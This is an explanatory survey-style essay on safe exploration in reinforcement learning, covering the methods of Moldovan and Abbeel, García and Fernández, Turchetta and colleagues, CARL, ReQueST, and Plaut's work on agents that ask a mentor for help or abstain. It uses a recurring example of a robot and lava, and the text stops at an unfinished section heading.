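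Cohen and Hutter's agent answers the objection more directly by asking a mentor to decide when every option looks worthless. This works if a competent mentor is available in time, but a car at full speed on an unfamiliar surface may have to act before a mentor can respond.

Pessimism has another weakness once an agent is already in an unseen state. If the car has never driven on snow, braking, steering and accelerating are all unfamiliar. Subtracting a penalty of 3 from each action's estimated value doesn't change which action has the highest estimate. The penalty changes the choice only if the agent knows more about some actions than others, as it did with the help button, which gave the same reward for every picture.

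## The view that agents should explore within limits they can recover from

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives three examples of people who enter unfamiliar states, but only ones they can get back from. A driver who wants to learn to handle a car on snow can first go slowly to a wide open space, where a skid does no damage. A novice with a radio-controlled helicopter lifts it barely off the ground and sets it down again. A skier stays out of a valley that has no lift back up.

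Researchers who favour this approach see the agent's ignorance as the root of the problem. If Alice's robot keeps away from an unfamiliar patch of red ground, it never learns whether the patch is lava or clay. An optimistic explorer such as R-MAX would find out by driving in. This approach instead lets the robot collect data under a restriction that makes catastrophe impossible, or at least unlikely. Any such restriction requires prior knowledge of the surroundings, because without it the robot can't tell whether even its first step is safe. The methods below need different kinds of knowledge, and each can fail in an unseen state that doesn't fit what the designer supplied.

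### Exploration within an episode and across episodes

An agent that maximises reward already has a reason to be careful, because a crash reduces its reward. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Exploring Safe Exploration*, explains why this often isn't enough, using a distinction he takes from Rohin Shah. Training usually consists of *episodes*, separate runs that each end in a reset. In *within-episode exploration*, an agent learns something it can use before the reset. For example, a self-driving car might gently test unfamiliar brakes at the start of a drive. Ordinary training encourages this, because the test helps the car get more reward in the same episode.

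*Across-episode exploration* collects data that will improve later episodes. The designer has to add it, for example through random actions or novelty bonuses, and it can lower the reward in the current episode. A random swerve near a cliff wrecks the car, though it may provide useful data about cliffs. Hubinger thinks research on safe exploration is mainly an attempt to make across-episode exploration less harmful, which matters most when an agent learns in the real world.

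Shah replied that machine learning researchers already use "safe exploration" to mean that an agent makes no accidental mistakes, as judged by the engineer. For example, the engineer might aim to train a self-driving car without a single collision, and can use their knowledge to guide the training. Alex Ray, who worked on Safety Gym (a set of test environments with goals to reach and hazards to avoid), expected episode boundaries to disappear, since people learn without them. Ray thought the two kinds of exploration would then merge. Hubinger answered that one could still ask whether training rewards a given act of exploration.

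If Alice's robot runs a finished policy, it drives into the lava because it overestimates the reward, not because it is exploring across episodes. Safe exploration could help her during training, by collecting data on unvisited parts of the test field without wrecking the robot. It could also help later, if the robot keeps learning in its new surroundings and treats its first days there as a trial.

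### Small changes to a policy that already works

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) starts from a policy that is safe but slow and improves it with small random changes. The agent stores cases, each containing a state, the action to take there and the state's estimated value. A state is *known*, and has a risk of 0, if its distance to the nearest stored state is at most a threshold θ (theta). Otherwise it is *unknown* and has a risk of 1. The agent can therefore assess risk without ever having reached a harmful state. Geibel and Wysotzki had earlier defined risk as the probability of reaching a harmful state, which an agent can learn only by reaching some.

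In the first stage, the agent copies the baseline. Its memory starts empty, so at first every state is unknown and the baseline chooses every action. The agent stores each state and the action chosen there as a case. When it later comes to a known state, it repeats the stored action. In a simulated parking task, it rarely needed the baseline after 40 to 50 attempts. A simpler approach, recording everything the baseline did, failed on a simulated helicopter. Even with 600,000 cases from 100 flights, the copy kept crashing because small errors carried it to states far from every stored case.

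In the second stage, the agent adds random noise to its stored actions. The noise has a standard deviation of σ (sigma), which García and Fernández call the risk parameter. If the noise leads the agent to an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the agent returns to a known one. The agent learns only from episodes whose reward is within 5% of the best so far, and it replaces a stored action only if the new one turned out better than expected. This is much gentler than ε-greedy exploration, which even at ε = 0.01 would take about 60 completely random actions during each 6,000-step helicopter flight in these tests.

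In the parking task, the baseline took a long route around an obstacle and earned 4.75 per attempt. With noise of σ = 0.0009, the car never hit anything but parked hardly better than the baseline. With σ = 0.09, it found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle. Over 500 attempts, it earned about 6.1 per attempt and had an average of 78.8 collisions. With σ = 0.9, it had more collisions and earned less. Similarly, in the helicopter task and a business simulation, low and medium noise caused no crashes or bankruptcies but left performance weak, while the best policies came with some failures. On the helicopter task, the high-noise setting earned nearly as much total reward as the method that won a 2009 competition, with far fewer crashes.

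The agent also became safer as it learned to balance a pole on a cart. In the high-noise runs, it failed 126 times in the first 4,000 episodes and 117 times in the next 8,000. The best policy keeps the pole upright and the cart in the middle of the track, so improving the policy moved the known states away from the failures. In the parking task, by contrast, the agent first improved by driving closer to the obstacle, which made a collision more likely.

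The method depends on the baseline being safe in the conditions where the agent explores. García and Fernández tested this by tripling the random disturbance to the car's steering after the car had learned to copy the baseline. The car then collided repeatedly, even with σ = 0, because the disturbance pushed it out of the known states and the baseline did not always bring it back. García and Fernández assume only that the baseline is safer than random actions in unknown states, and say that some exploration will inevitably risk a harmful state.

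Alice's robot could recognise lava as unknown if its description of the lava were far from every stored case. It would then hand control to the baseline, which helps only if the baseline acts safely near lava. If her classifier labels lava as dirt, the distance to the nearest stored case may be zero, in which case the robot will treat the lava as known and safe.

### Always keeping a way back

A baseline policy keeps the agent near states it already knows. Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent go further if it can probably return. Many proofs about exploration assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Every mistake is then reversible, so the agent can safely try everything. This assumption fails for most physical systems. For example, a helicopter that has crashed can't fly back.

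Moldovan and Abbeel therefore make returnability a requirement on the agent's policy. Imagine that the designer may recall the agent at a random time T, when it will be in some state S_T. A policy is δ-safe (delta-safe) if

average probability of getting home from S_T ≥ δ

The average covers the possible recall times, the paths the policy could take, and all the environments the agent hasn't ruled out. With δ = 0.98, the agent accepts a 2% chance of being stranded when the recall comes.

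The agent needs a single return policy that works across the possible environments. Suppose the exit from a valley is on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half, and a wrong turn is fatal. Every environment has a way back, but the agent doesn't know which way to turn, so its chance of returning is 50%.

Their first experiment uses a grid in which each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can step down any distance but can climb only one level at a time. Suppose it starts at height 3, next to a square of height 1. If it steps down, it can't climb straight back. The only other way back is a loop that rises gradually to height 4, crosses one square the agent hasn't seen, and returns to the starting square. The agent can complete the loop unless the unseen square has height 1, so if the five heights are equally likely, its chance of getting back is 80%. The agent should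 step down if δ is 0.7 but not if it is 0.9.

A planner that uses only the *average* environment overestimates the chance of getting home. In that environment, each attempt at the last step has an 80% chance of success and a failed attempt can be repeated until it works, so the planner calculates that the agent is certain to get home. In reality, the square's height is fixed, so if the first attempt fails, all the others will too.

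Moldovan and Abbeel correct for this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty on each attempt, which here is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The planner's model predicts an average of 1.25 attempts, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimated chance of return is 0.6. This is below the true chance of 0.8, so the estimate is conservative. They use this lower bound because deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in large environments. Their algorithm first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that keeps the lower bound above δ. It recalculates both after every step.

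In a second experiment, a simulated rover spent 15,000 steps exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. It could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees. The table gives the reduction in its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, so a higher number means it learned more.

| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

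The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 requirement to the average map did as badly. A stranded agent collects no more data, so safety and learning aren't always in conflict. But among the rovers with a proper safety requirement, those that took more risk learned more, and a requirement of δ = 1 made exploration impossible.

The method needs an accurate set of possible environments. The rover knows which slopes it can climb and is unsure only about heights. If none of its possible maps included sand that could trap a wheel, it would estimate a high chance of return from a flat patch of soft sand and drive in. An agent can also do harm and still get home. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room can return to its starting square, so requiring a way home wouldn't stop it unless the designer defined "home" to include an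 intact vase.

### Growing a region certified as safe

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, require every state the agent enters to be safe, and also require that the agent can leave it safely. They assume that a state is safe if a measurable quantity, the *safety feature*, is at or above a threshold h. The agent doesn't know the value for each state in advance.

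The agent begins in a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe. It predicts the safety feature elsewhere with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that assumes nearby states have similar values. The model gives each state a most likely value and a range around it, and the range narrows near the agent's measurements. The agent also knows a limit L on how fast the feature can change with distance. If l(s′) is the lower end of the range at a safe state s′, and d is the distance from s′ to a new state s, the agent certifies s when

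l(s′) − L · d ≥ h

Suppose the threshold is 0, the feature can change by at most 2 per metre, and its lowest plausible value at the starting point is 5. The agent can then certify states up to 2.5 metres away. It moves 2 metres and measures the feature there, which raises the lowest plausible value at that point to 3.5. The agent can then certify another 1.75 metres, so the safe region extends to 3.75 metres. The agent learns that a state is safe before entering it, which neither an exploration bonus nor a penalty for crashing would let it do.

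Before it enters a certified state, the agent also checks that it can reach it from the existing safe region and return through other certified states. It measures only states where a favourable result could certify others, and goes to the one it is least sure about. It stops when the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can set as close to 1 as desired, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. It also requires a safe starting region, a correct limit on how fast the feature changes, and a Gaussian process that suits the terrain.

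The researchers tested the algorithm on a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars with a hill that the simulated rover couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. The rover explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe action. Without the check for a way back, the rover soon got stuck. Without the slope limit, it crossed the edge of the crater and tried an unsafe move, as did a rover that moved at random.

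This rover test used a narrower safety margin than the proof requires. The proof sets the margin on either side of the model's prediction by multiplying the model's standard deviation by a factor that grows with the number of measurements. For a 1% chance of failure and 100 measurements, this factor is more than 480, even if the formula's term for the information in the measurements is only 1. The researchers used about 1.4 and also tuned the model to the terrain. They say that a guarantee over many steps makes the agent very conservative. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm can work on smooth terrain, but the proof doesn't cover the settings they used.

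The method would help Alice only if the smoothness assumption holds. Suppose her robot has a thermometer, and its safety feature is the number of degrees left before the ground would damage it. If the ground warms gradually towards the lava, this margin shrinks towards the threshold as the robot approaches, and the robot will stop in time. A ditch with vertical sides gives no such warning. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee safety if the feature may jump without warning and the agent has no other knowledge. The designer must also choose the right feature to measure, because a rover that checks only slopes would classify a flat pool of acid as safe.

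### Limiting the expected cost

Many researchers use a more general formulation, the *constrained Markov decision process*. The agent receives a reward r and a separate cost c at each step. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent's task is to

maximise E[Σ γ^t · r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t · c_t] ≤ d

where t is the number of steps taken so far, γ is the discount factor and d is the most cost the designer will accept. The second stage of Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm is a problem of this kind, with the chance of return as the constraint. They solve it exactly by linear programming, which is practical only if the agent can list the states.

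Agents with neural networks often use a *Lagrange multiplier* instead. This is a number λ (lambda) that sets a price on the cost. The agent maximises

expected reward − λ · (expected cost − d)

and after each round the training program updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − d))

Here η (eta) is the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below, so the designer doesn't have to guess in advance how many points to deduct for a collision.

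Suppose a car can drive fast, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, or slowly, for a reward of 6 and a cost of 0.5. The limit is 1, η is 0.5, and λ starts at 0. The car drives fast in the first round because the cost has no weight when λ is 0. This exceeds the limit by 3, so λ rises to 1.5. Driving fast is now worth 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4 and driving slowly 6 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 5.25, leaving out the term λ · d, which is the same for both. The car slows down, and λ falls by 0.25 per round. When λ reaches 1, driving fast is worth 6 and driving slowly 5.5, so the car speeds up again and λ jumps to 2.5. From then on, the car repeats a cycle of six slow rounds and one fast one. The average cost is (6 × 0.5 + 4) / 7 = 1, exactly the limit, although one round in seven far exceeds it.

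Real training usually adjusts the policy gradually, so the swings can be smaller than in this example. But the method still constrains only an average, so individual runs may break the limit. It also raises the penalty only after the agent has caused harm, so the agent has to collide with things to learn about collisions. Ray repeats a joke among researchers that current agents learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. This is tolerable in a simulator, but not when the harm must never happen even once.

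The method also needs a cost signal for every harm that matters. Alice's robot never received a cost for lava in training. If its learned cost estimate for lava is 0, then λ times that estimate is 0 however large λ becomes. A reward that leaves out lava has the same fault. Hubinger regards such constraints as part of the agent's objective, written in a different form. On that view, they are mostly a way to specify what the designer wants, and they make exploration safer only to the extent that they restrict it during training.

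### Learning about catastrophe in a simulator

An agent could also learn from crashes where they do little harm, then use that experience where a crash would be serious. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) compares this to an experienced driver in a rental car, who takes the first turns slowly and wide until the steering feels familiar. The paper's method, CARL, first trains an agent in many simulated environments that differ in some hidden way, such as the width of the car. An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict the next state and whether it will be catastrophic. The agent isn't told which environment it is in, so the spread of the networks' predictions includes uncertainty about the vehicle.

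The agent then moves to a new environment where it must avoid catastrophes. At each step, it uses the ensemble to predict the results of many possible sequences of actions. One version of CARL scores each sequence by the average of the worst half of its predicted rewards. For example, the ensemble might predict rewards of 10, 9, 2 and 1 for a fast turn, and 5, 5, 4 and 4 for a slow one. The fast turn has a higher overall average, 5.5 compared with 4.5, but its worst half averages 1.5 and the slow turn's averages 4, so the agent turns slowly.

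The other version predicts catastrophe directly and scores a sequence of actions A as

R(A) − λ · g(A)

R(A) is the average predicted reward, and λ is now a fixed weight. To compute g(A), the agent adds up the share of networks that predict a catastrophe at each step. If two of five networks predict a collision at one step and one of five at the next, g(A) is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The agent executes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. It also keeps training the ensemble on these results, so it becomes less cautious as its predictions improve.

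Zhang and colleagues tested CARL on four tasks, each with a target environment outside the range used for training:

- A simulated car had to turn a corner without touching the edge of the road. Its width was between 0.05 and 0.1 in training and up to 0.2 in the test.
- A cart had to balance a pole with a length between 0.4 and 0.8 in training and up to 2.5 in the test.
- A two-legged running robot had one disabled joint, which was a different joint in the test.
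- A robot hand had to rotate two balls in its palm, and the test included larger balls.

With the widest car, only the version that predicts catastrophe completed the turn. It slowed down and swung wide, and sometimes backed up to try again. Other methods hit the edge in nearly every one of the ten adaptation episodes. With the running robot, this version reached a reward of about 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 for an agent with the same kind of model but no caution. It also had the fewest catastrophes. In the hand task, the cautious agent dropped the balls less often at every size.

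The version that uses only the worst rewards was less reliable. It reached just 750 with the running robot and dropped the balls more often than the agent without caution. Low reward was a poor substitute for predicting harm directly. Labels for catastrophic states are therefore important, and the simulator has to supply them.

The pole task shows a limit of caution. With poles of length 1.5 or more, nearly every method, including CARL, failed in almost every episode. CARL got more reward because it kept the pole up for longer. Its networks had learned what a falling pole looks like, but they couldn't predict the motion of such a long pole well enough for CARL to prevent the fall.

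All these tests change the size of something familiar or disable a different part of the same body, whereas lava is a new kind of danger. If Alice's simulator contains ditches and walls but no lava, her networks will have learned to predict collisions and falls, and they may all predict a low chance of catastrophe from lava. She could add lava to the simulator, where the robot could burn up repeatedly without damaging a real robot, but only if she thought of that danger in advance.

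### Asking a person about imagined behaviour

CARL learns how to avoid known kinds of catastrophe, but an agent may also need to find out which states the designer considers catastrophic. Hubinger points out that exploration can improve an agent's ability to pursue its current goal without correcting that goal. Alice's robot could spend years exploring for faster routes without ever testing whether her reward function assigns the right reward to red ground.

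*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that lets an agent learn about harmful states from a person's feedback without entering them. First, an agent moves around the training environment, usually at random, and a generative model learns from the recordings to produce imagined sequences of states and actions. A person then sees some of these sequences and labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. An ensemble of networks learns to predict the labels, and an agent plans using those predictions as its reward.

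The program chooses each imagined sequence τ (tau) to maximise

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

The second term favours sequences that are realistic according to the generative model, and λ sets its weight. The first term, J, has four versions, and the program produces one query with each. The first version selects behaviour on which the reward networks disagree. The second selects behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so that the person can correct any overestimates that a planner would otherwise exploit. The third selects behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which supplies examples of unsafe states, and the fourth selects behaviour unlike anything the person has already labelled.

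In the main safety test, an agent had to cross a square area to a goal in the lower left while avoiding a trap in the upper right. It started in the lower left during training, so it rarely came near the trap. In the test, it started in the upper right and had to go around the trap. Two comparison methods used feedback only on states that an agent had visited. They didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents fell into the trap in 75% of tests. ReQueST's reward model recognised all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap.

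The result depends on λ, which the researchers set to 0 here so that the program could generate questions about any position in the square, whether or not the agent could reach it in training. They designed the task as a basic check in which this setting should work and strict realism should fail. In a car-racing game, where training and test were similar, strict realism worked best. The right setting therefore depends on how much deployment will differ from training, which the designer doesn't know when the harmful states are unseen.

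The generative model also has to be able to produce the unfamiliar state. In another test, the agent had to classify handwritten digits from 0 to 4 after learning from digits from 5 to 9. ReQueST did much better than the comparison methods, but the researchers had trained its generative model on all ten digits, so the test digits were new only to the reward model. A generative model trained only on recordings from Alice's test field, which has no lava, is unlikely to produce any. ReQueST could help her robot with a far corner of the field that it never visited, as in the square with the trap, but it would help much less with terrain that the field doesn't contain.

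Two other features of the experiments made the problem easier. A program that knew the true reward answered every question, so no person had to interpret a blurred or impossible scene. The recordings used to train the generative model may also include real visits to unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues reply that the same model can serve many later tasks, so each task doesn't need new recordings, and that a designer could use recordings of careful experts or past accidents instead of random movement.

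*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) applied ReQueST to a three-dimensional simulated world and reduced unsafe behaviour to about a tenth of what is typical in reinforcement learning. The remaining incidents can fall close to zero if people avoid harm while making the recordings, or if the recordings come from work they were doing anyway. The method needs no written definition of safety, but people must be able to recognise states that are unsafe or close to it. This may be easy with a picture of a robot at the edge of a lava field, if the model can draw one, but it would be harder with a chemical that looks like water or damage that appears only after the recording ends.

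## The view that agents should recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help

ReQueST collects a person's answers before deployment, so it covers only the dangers that its generative model can produce. Alice's robot could instead ask for help when it reaches the lava, if it notices that it has never seen such ground before. Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* builds a research agenda on the idea that an agent should recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, ask for help, and do nothing harmful while it waits.

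### Why the training data may not settle what to do

Plaut reasons that designers seldom deploy a system they have watched cause harm, so harm in deployment often comes from a difference between deployment and training. For example, US investigators found that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify people crossing outside a crosswalk. Some failures may instead come from a rare fault that was present in training but that testers missed.

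Broader training makes unfamiliar situations less frequent, but Plaut expects them to keep arising because the world changes after training ends. The agent would then have to generalise correctly every time, and sometimes the training data don't contain enough information for that. Suppose a robot learns to make coffee on tables that hold only mugs and ingredients, but in deployment a vase is in the way. Breaking the vase could be bad, good or neutral, and the training data are consistent with all three. A larger network or longer training on the same data would not help, because the data contain no information about whether people want the vase left intact.

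*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) presents the same point as a puzzle. Call behaviour "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. For the coffee robot, the condition might be that there is no vase on the table. If the condition held throughout training, every safe example is also a saferous one, so the data can't show which rule the program learned. The training data therefore can't rule out dangerous behaviour, but the puzzle doesn't show that it is likely, because learning programs favour some rules over others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more formally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals can produce an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong one in other environments.

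Hadfield-Menell and colleagues addressed this ambiguity in Lavaland by having the robot plan for the worst reward function that fitted the evidence. Plaut wants the agent to get the missing information from a person. There may soon be too many agents for people to watch all the time, and people react too slowly to check every action. A second AI system watching the agent might misjudge the same unfamiliar situation. The agent therefore has to decide for itself when it needs help.

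### Learning when one mistake can be final

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when such an agent can have a mathematical guarantee about avoiding catastrophe. Most learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. A typical algorithm might make about √T mistakes in T steps, so its average number of mistakes per step shrinks towards zero as T grows. But it would still make about 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps, and any one of them could destroy Alice's robot.

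In their model, the agent observes a state at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a in state x avoids catastrophe at that step, if none has happened before. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of its payoffs, so a payoff of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps gives it only a 37% chance. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The researchers want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the run gets longer. The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality people find out whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

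An agent that seldom asks has to reuse old answers in new states. The researchers therefore assume *local generalisation*:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in state x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two states, and L is a constant. Suppose ground temperature is all that matters and L is 0.01 per degree. If the mentor drove over ground at 40 degrees, a robot that does the same at 42 degrees adds at most 0.02 to the risk the mentor would have taken at 42 degrees.

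Even with this assumption, the task is impossible in general. Take states that lie on a line from 0 to 1, with L = 1, and divide the line into 1,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that rises to 1 in 2,000 mid-section and averages 1 in 4,000. The safe action varies at random between sections, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. An agent that asks 100 questions in a million steps has no answer for at least 900 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 risky steps and has almost no chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas the mentor always avoids it. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent's regret approaches 1 if its rate of asking falls to zero.

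### How the agent decides when to ask

The guarantee becomes possible if the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn. The researchers measure simplicity by the *VC dimension* of a set of policies, which is the largest number of states on which those policies can produce every combination of two actions. Rules of the form "turn back if the ground is hotter than some limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because no limit makes the robot turn back at 40 degrees and drive on at 60. In the example where the guarantee is impossible, the dimension grows with the number of sections. The researchers also assume that new states come from distributions that don't concentrate too heavily on any small set of states. They can drop this assumption if the set of policies has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter condition that the temperature rules don't meet.

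In their algorithm, the agent keeps a weight for each of a finite set of candidate policies. At random moments it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. At other times it picks a policy at random, in proportion to the weights. Before taking the action that policy proposes, the agent searches its store of the mentor's answers for the nearest state where the mentor took the *same action*. If that state is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor, copies the answer and adds it to the store.

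Suppose the store contains examples of the mentor driving on at 20 and 40 degrees and turning back at 78, and the threshold is 5 degrees. The robot reaches ground at 80 degrees. If its policy proposes driving on, the nearest example of that action is 40 degrees away, so it asks for help. If the policy proposes turning back, the nearest example is 2 degrees away, so it turns back without asking.

The weights limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's choice, and the distance check limits the harm each departure can do. For a longer run, the designer sets a smaller threshold, so that the harm per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a run of a million steps with a single feature such as temperature allows about 100 mistakes, each adding 0.01 percentage points to the risk, for a total of 1%. The agent asks roughly 100,000 questions,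 or one every ten steps. With ten features, the same formulas give an added risk of 52% and 720,000 questions, so the guarantee would be meaningful only over far longer runs.

As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the guarantee is limited by how good the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better to avoid a high-stakes use if no reliably safe mentor exists for it. Their agent must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's, though it needn't know L. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, it doesn't have to reason about an enormous collection of possible worlds.

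### When actions have lasting effects

In that model, the agent tries only to avoid catastrophe, and the researchers left open whether it could also earn a high reward in a world that its actions change permanently. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it can in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their agent moves through a Markov decision process that may have infinitely many states, some of which it can never leave, and nobody resets it.

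*Safe Learning* illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. Many earlier analyses would count an agent in Hell as successful, because they compare its later actions only with others available in the same state, and in Hell all actions are equally bad. *Safe Learning* instead compares the agent's whole run with a run by the mentor from the same start. If the reward per step is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, an agent that goes to Hell on the first of 100 steps earns 99 less than a mentor who goes to Heaven on that step.

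The proof reuses the earlier safety result. If an algorithm is guaranteed to add at most a certain total risk of catastrophe, it loses at most T + 1 times that risk in reward, where T is the number of steps. With an added risk of 0.01 over 1,000 steps, the agent loses at most about 10 of a possible 1,000. This step works because the agent never observes its payoffs, so the safety guarantee holds for every suitable payoff function at once. The researchers can therefore choose one that represents the chance of moving into particular states, and conclude that the agent reaches states about as good as the mentor's.

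The new analysis also lowers the number of questions, from 720,000 to about 530,000 in the example with ten features. The agent would still ask on more than half of all steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are barely better than constant asking when there are many features. This is partly because their agent starts with no data, so its questions have to cover the whole space of states. They expect an initial set of recordings to help considerably.

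Both papers require the agent to measure accurately how far a new state is from those it has asked about. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a useful description must place them far apart. This check also fails if Alice's classifier labels lava as dirt. The researchers compare this requirement to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

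### Holding back when there is no mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives the agent a safe fallback for when nobody is available to answer. At each step, the agent can either *commit*, following a policy it learned earlier, or *abstain*. Abstaining always earns 0 and doesn't reveal what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy does well in a fully familiar state, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that state.

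An agent that tries everything once, by always committing on its first step, can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar states are common enough that the average distance is infinite. Caution doesn't solve the problem either if every state is very unfamiliar. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, every state is at a distance of 1,000, and L is 1. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. Testing once could lose 999, and never testing could miss a total gain of 1,000, so no strategy is good in both cases.

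Their algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar state, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of the number of steps, or 13.8 for a million steps. The agent always abstains outside it. The region consists of small cells, and the agent commits in a cell unless

average reward so far + margin for limited data + margin for variation within the cell < 0

Suppose a cell has an average reward of −0.5 and the variation margin is 0.1. While the data margin is 0.6, the sum is 0.2 and the agent keeps trying. After more tries the data margin falls to 0.3, the sum becomes −0.1, and the agent abstains there from then on. The agent is therefore optimistic inside the region. This is tolerable over a run of a million steps because, with L = 1, the average loss in any state within a distance of 13.8 is at most 13.8.

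Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average loss per step, compared with always making the better choice, falls to zero for any fixed distribution of states. The agent must know L and the amount of noise in its rewards, and the states must arrive independently of one another and of its actions. The researchers note that no error in their model is strictly irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. Alice's robot, by contrast, could never make up for driving into lava. Their guarantee, like Turchetta and colleagues', also fails where danger begins abruptly.

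### Whether agents can detect unfamiliar situations

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested real detectors in CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. In the tests it was somewhere else, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, as earlier researchers had found. Whenever the agent asked for help, an expert chose its next action. The expert was a second agent trained on levels like those in the test. Each method ran on 1,000 levels.

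Five of the methods used the agent's own confidence to decide when to ask for help. In one, the agent asked when the probability of its most likely action fell below the 20th percentile of the values recorded in training. All five did better than never asking. But with a threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asked on very close to 20% of steps, which suggests that it was about as confident on the new levels as on the training levels. It rarely asked when it encountered the misplaced coin, and most of its requests came at the right-hand wall, after it had gone wrong.

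The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a more sophisticated detector that trains a network to fit the training observations into the smallest possible sphere and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. It barely improved on the confidence methods when applied to the game's images. It did better with the agent's internal features, but the researchers found no link between its alarms and the misplaced coin. Asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the confidence methods and roughly equalled Deep SVDD. Random requests occur throughout the level, so some come before the agent has missed the coin.

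To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. Both did far better than all the other methods. The controller that received the game image called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that received only the agent's internal features called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without. It had learned to call near ledges, where the coin was often placed. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all, because the agent never needed to detect it in training. Similarly, Alice's robot could learn to ignore the colour of the ground, and a detector built on its features would then miss lava.

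In a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarises, the expert kept control for the rest of the level once the agent had asked for help. The random baseline now decided only once, at the start of each level, whether to ask. An ensemble and Deep SVDD did not beat it. The two best methods were a simple confidence threshold and a rule that asks with a fixed probability at every step. With a probability of 1%, that rule has asked by step 50 in 39% of runs and by step 300 in 95%, so in practice it asks for help when a level is taking too long.

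The success of such a crude rule depends on the game. Running to the wrong place in CoinRun only wastes time, as Plaut notes, so an agent that asks for help late can still complete the level. The confidence threshold, which did worse than random asking in the first study, may have succeeded for a similar reason, since an expert who keeps control can go back for the coin. Neither rule would protect a robot that reaches the lava on its tenth step. A small object in a new place is also a subtler change than most detectors have to handle, and a glowing field of lava might be easier to notice. *YRC-Bench* (2025) tests methods for deciding when to hand over control in a wider range of environments, from small grids to simulated robot arms, with trained agents as the experts.

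Detectors have had some success with language models. In one project from MATS, an AI safety research programme, researchers combined a guard model, which monitors another model for harm, with two measures of how unusual a text is. This raised the share of problems caught from 39% to 45%, a larger gain than came from using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studies customer-service agents that fail without any error message. How much a run differed from successful ones was a usable sign of failure. But the step where a run went wrong tended to be near the end, so simple rules based on a step's position could help locate it without detecting anything unusual.

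### Telling language models that they may quit

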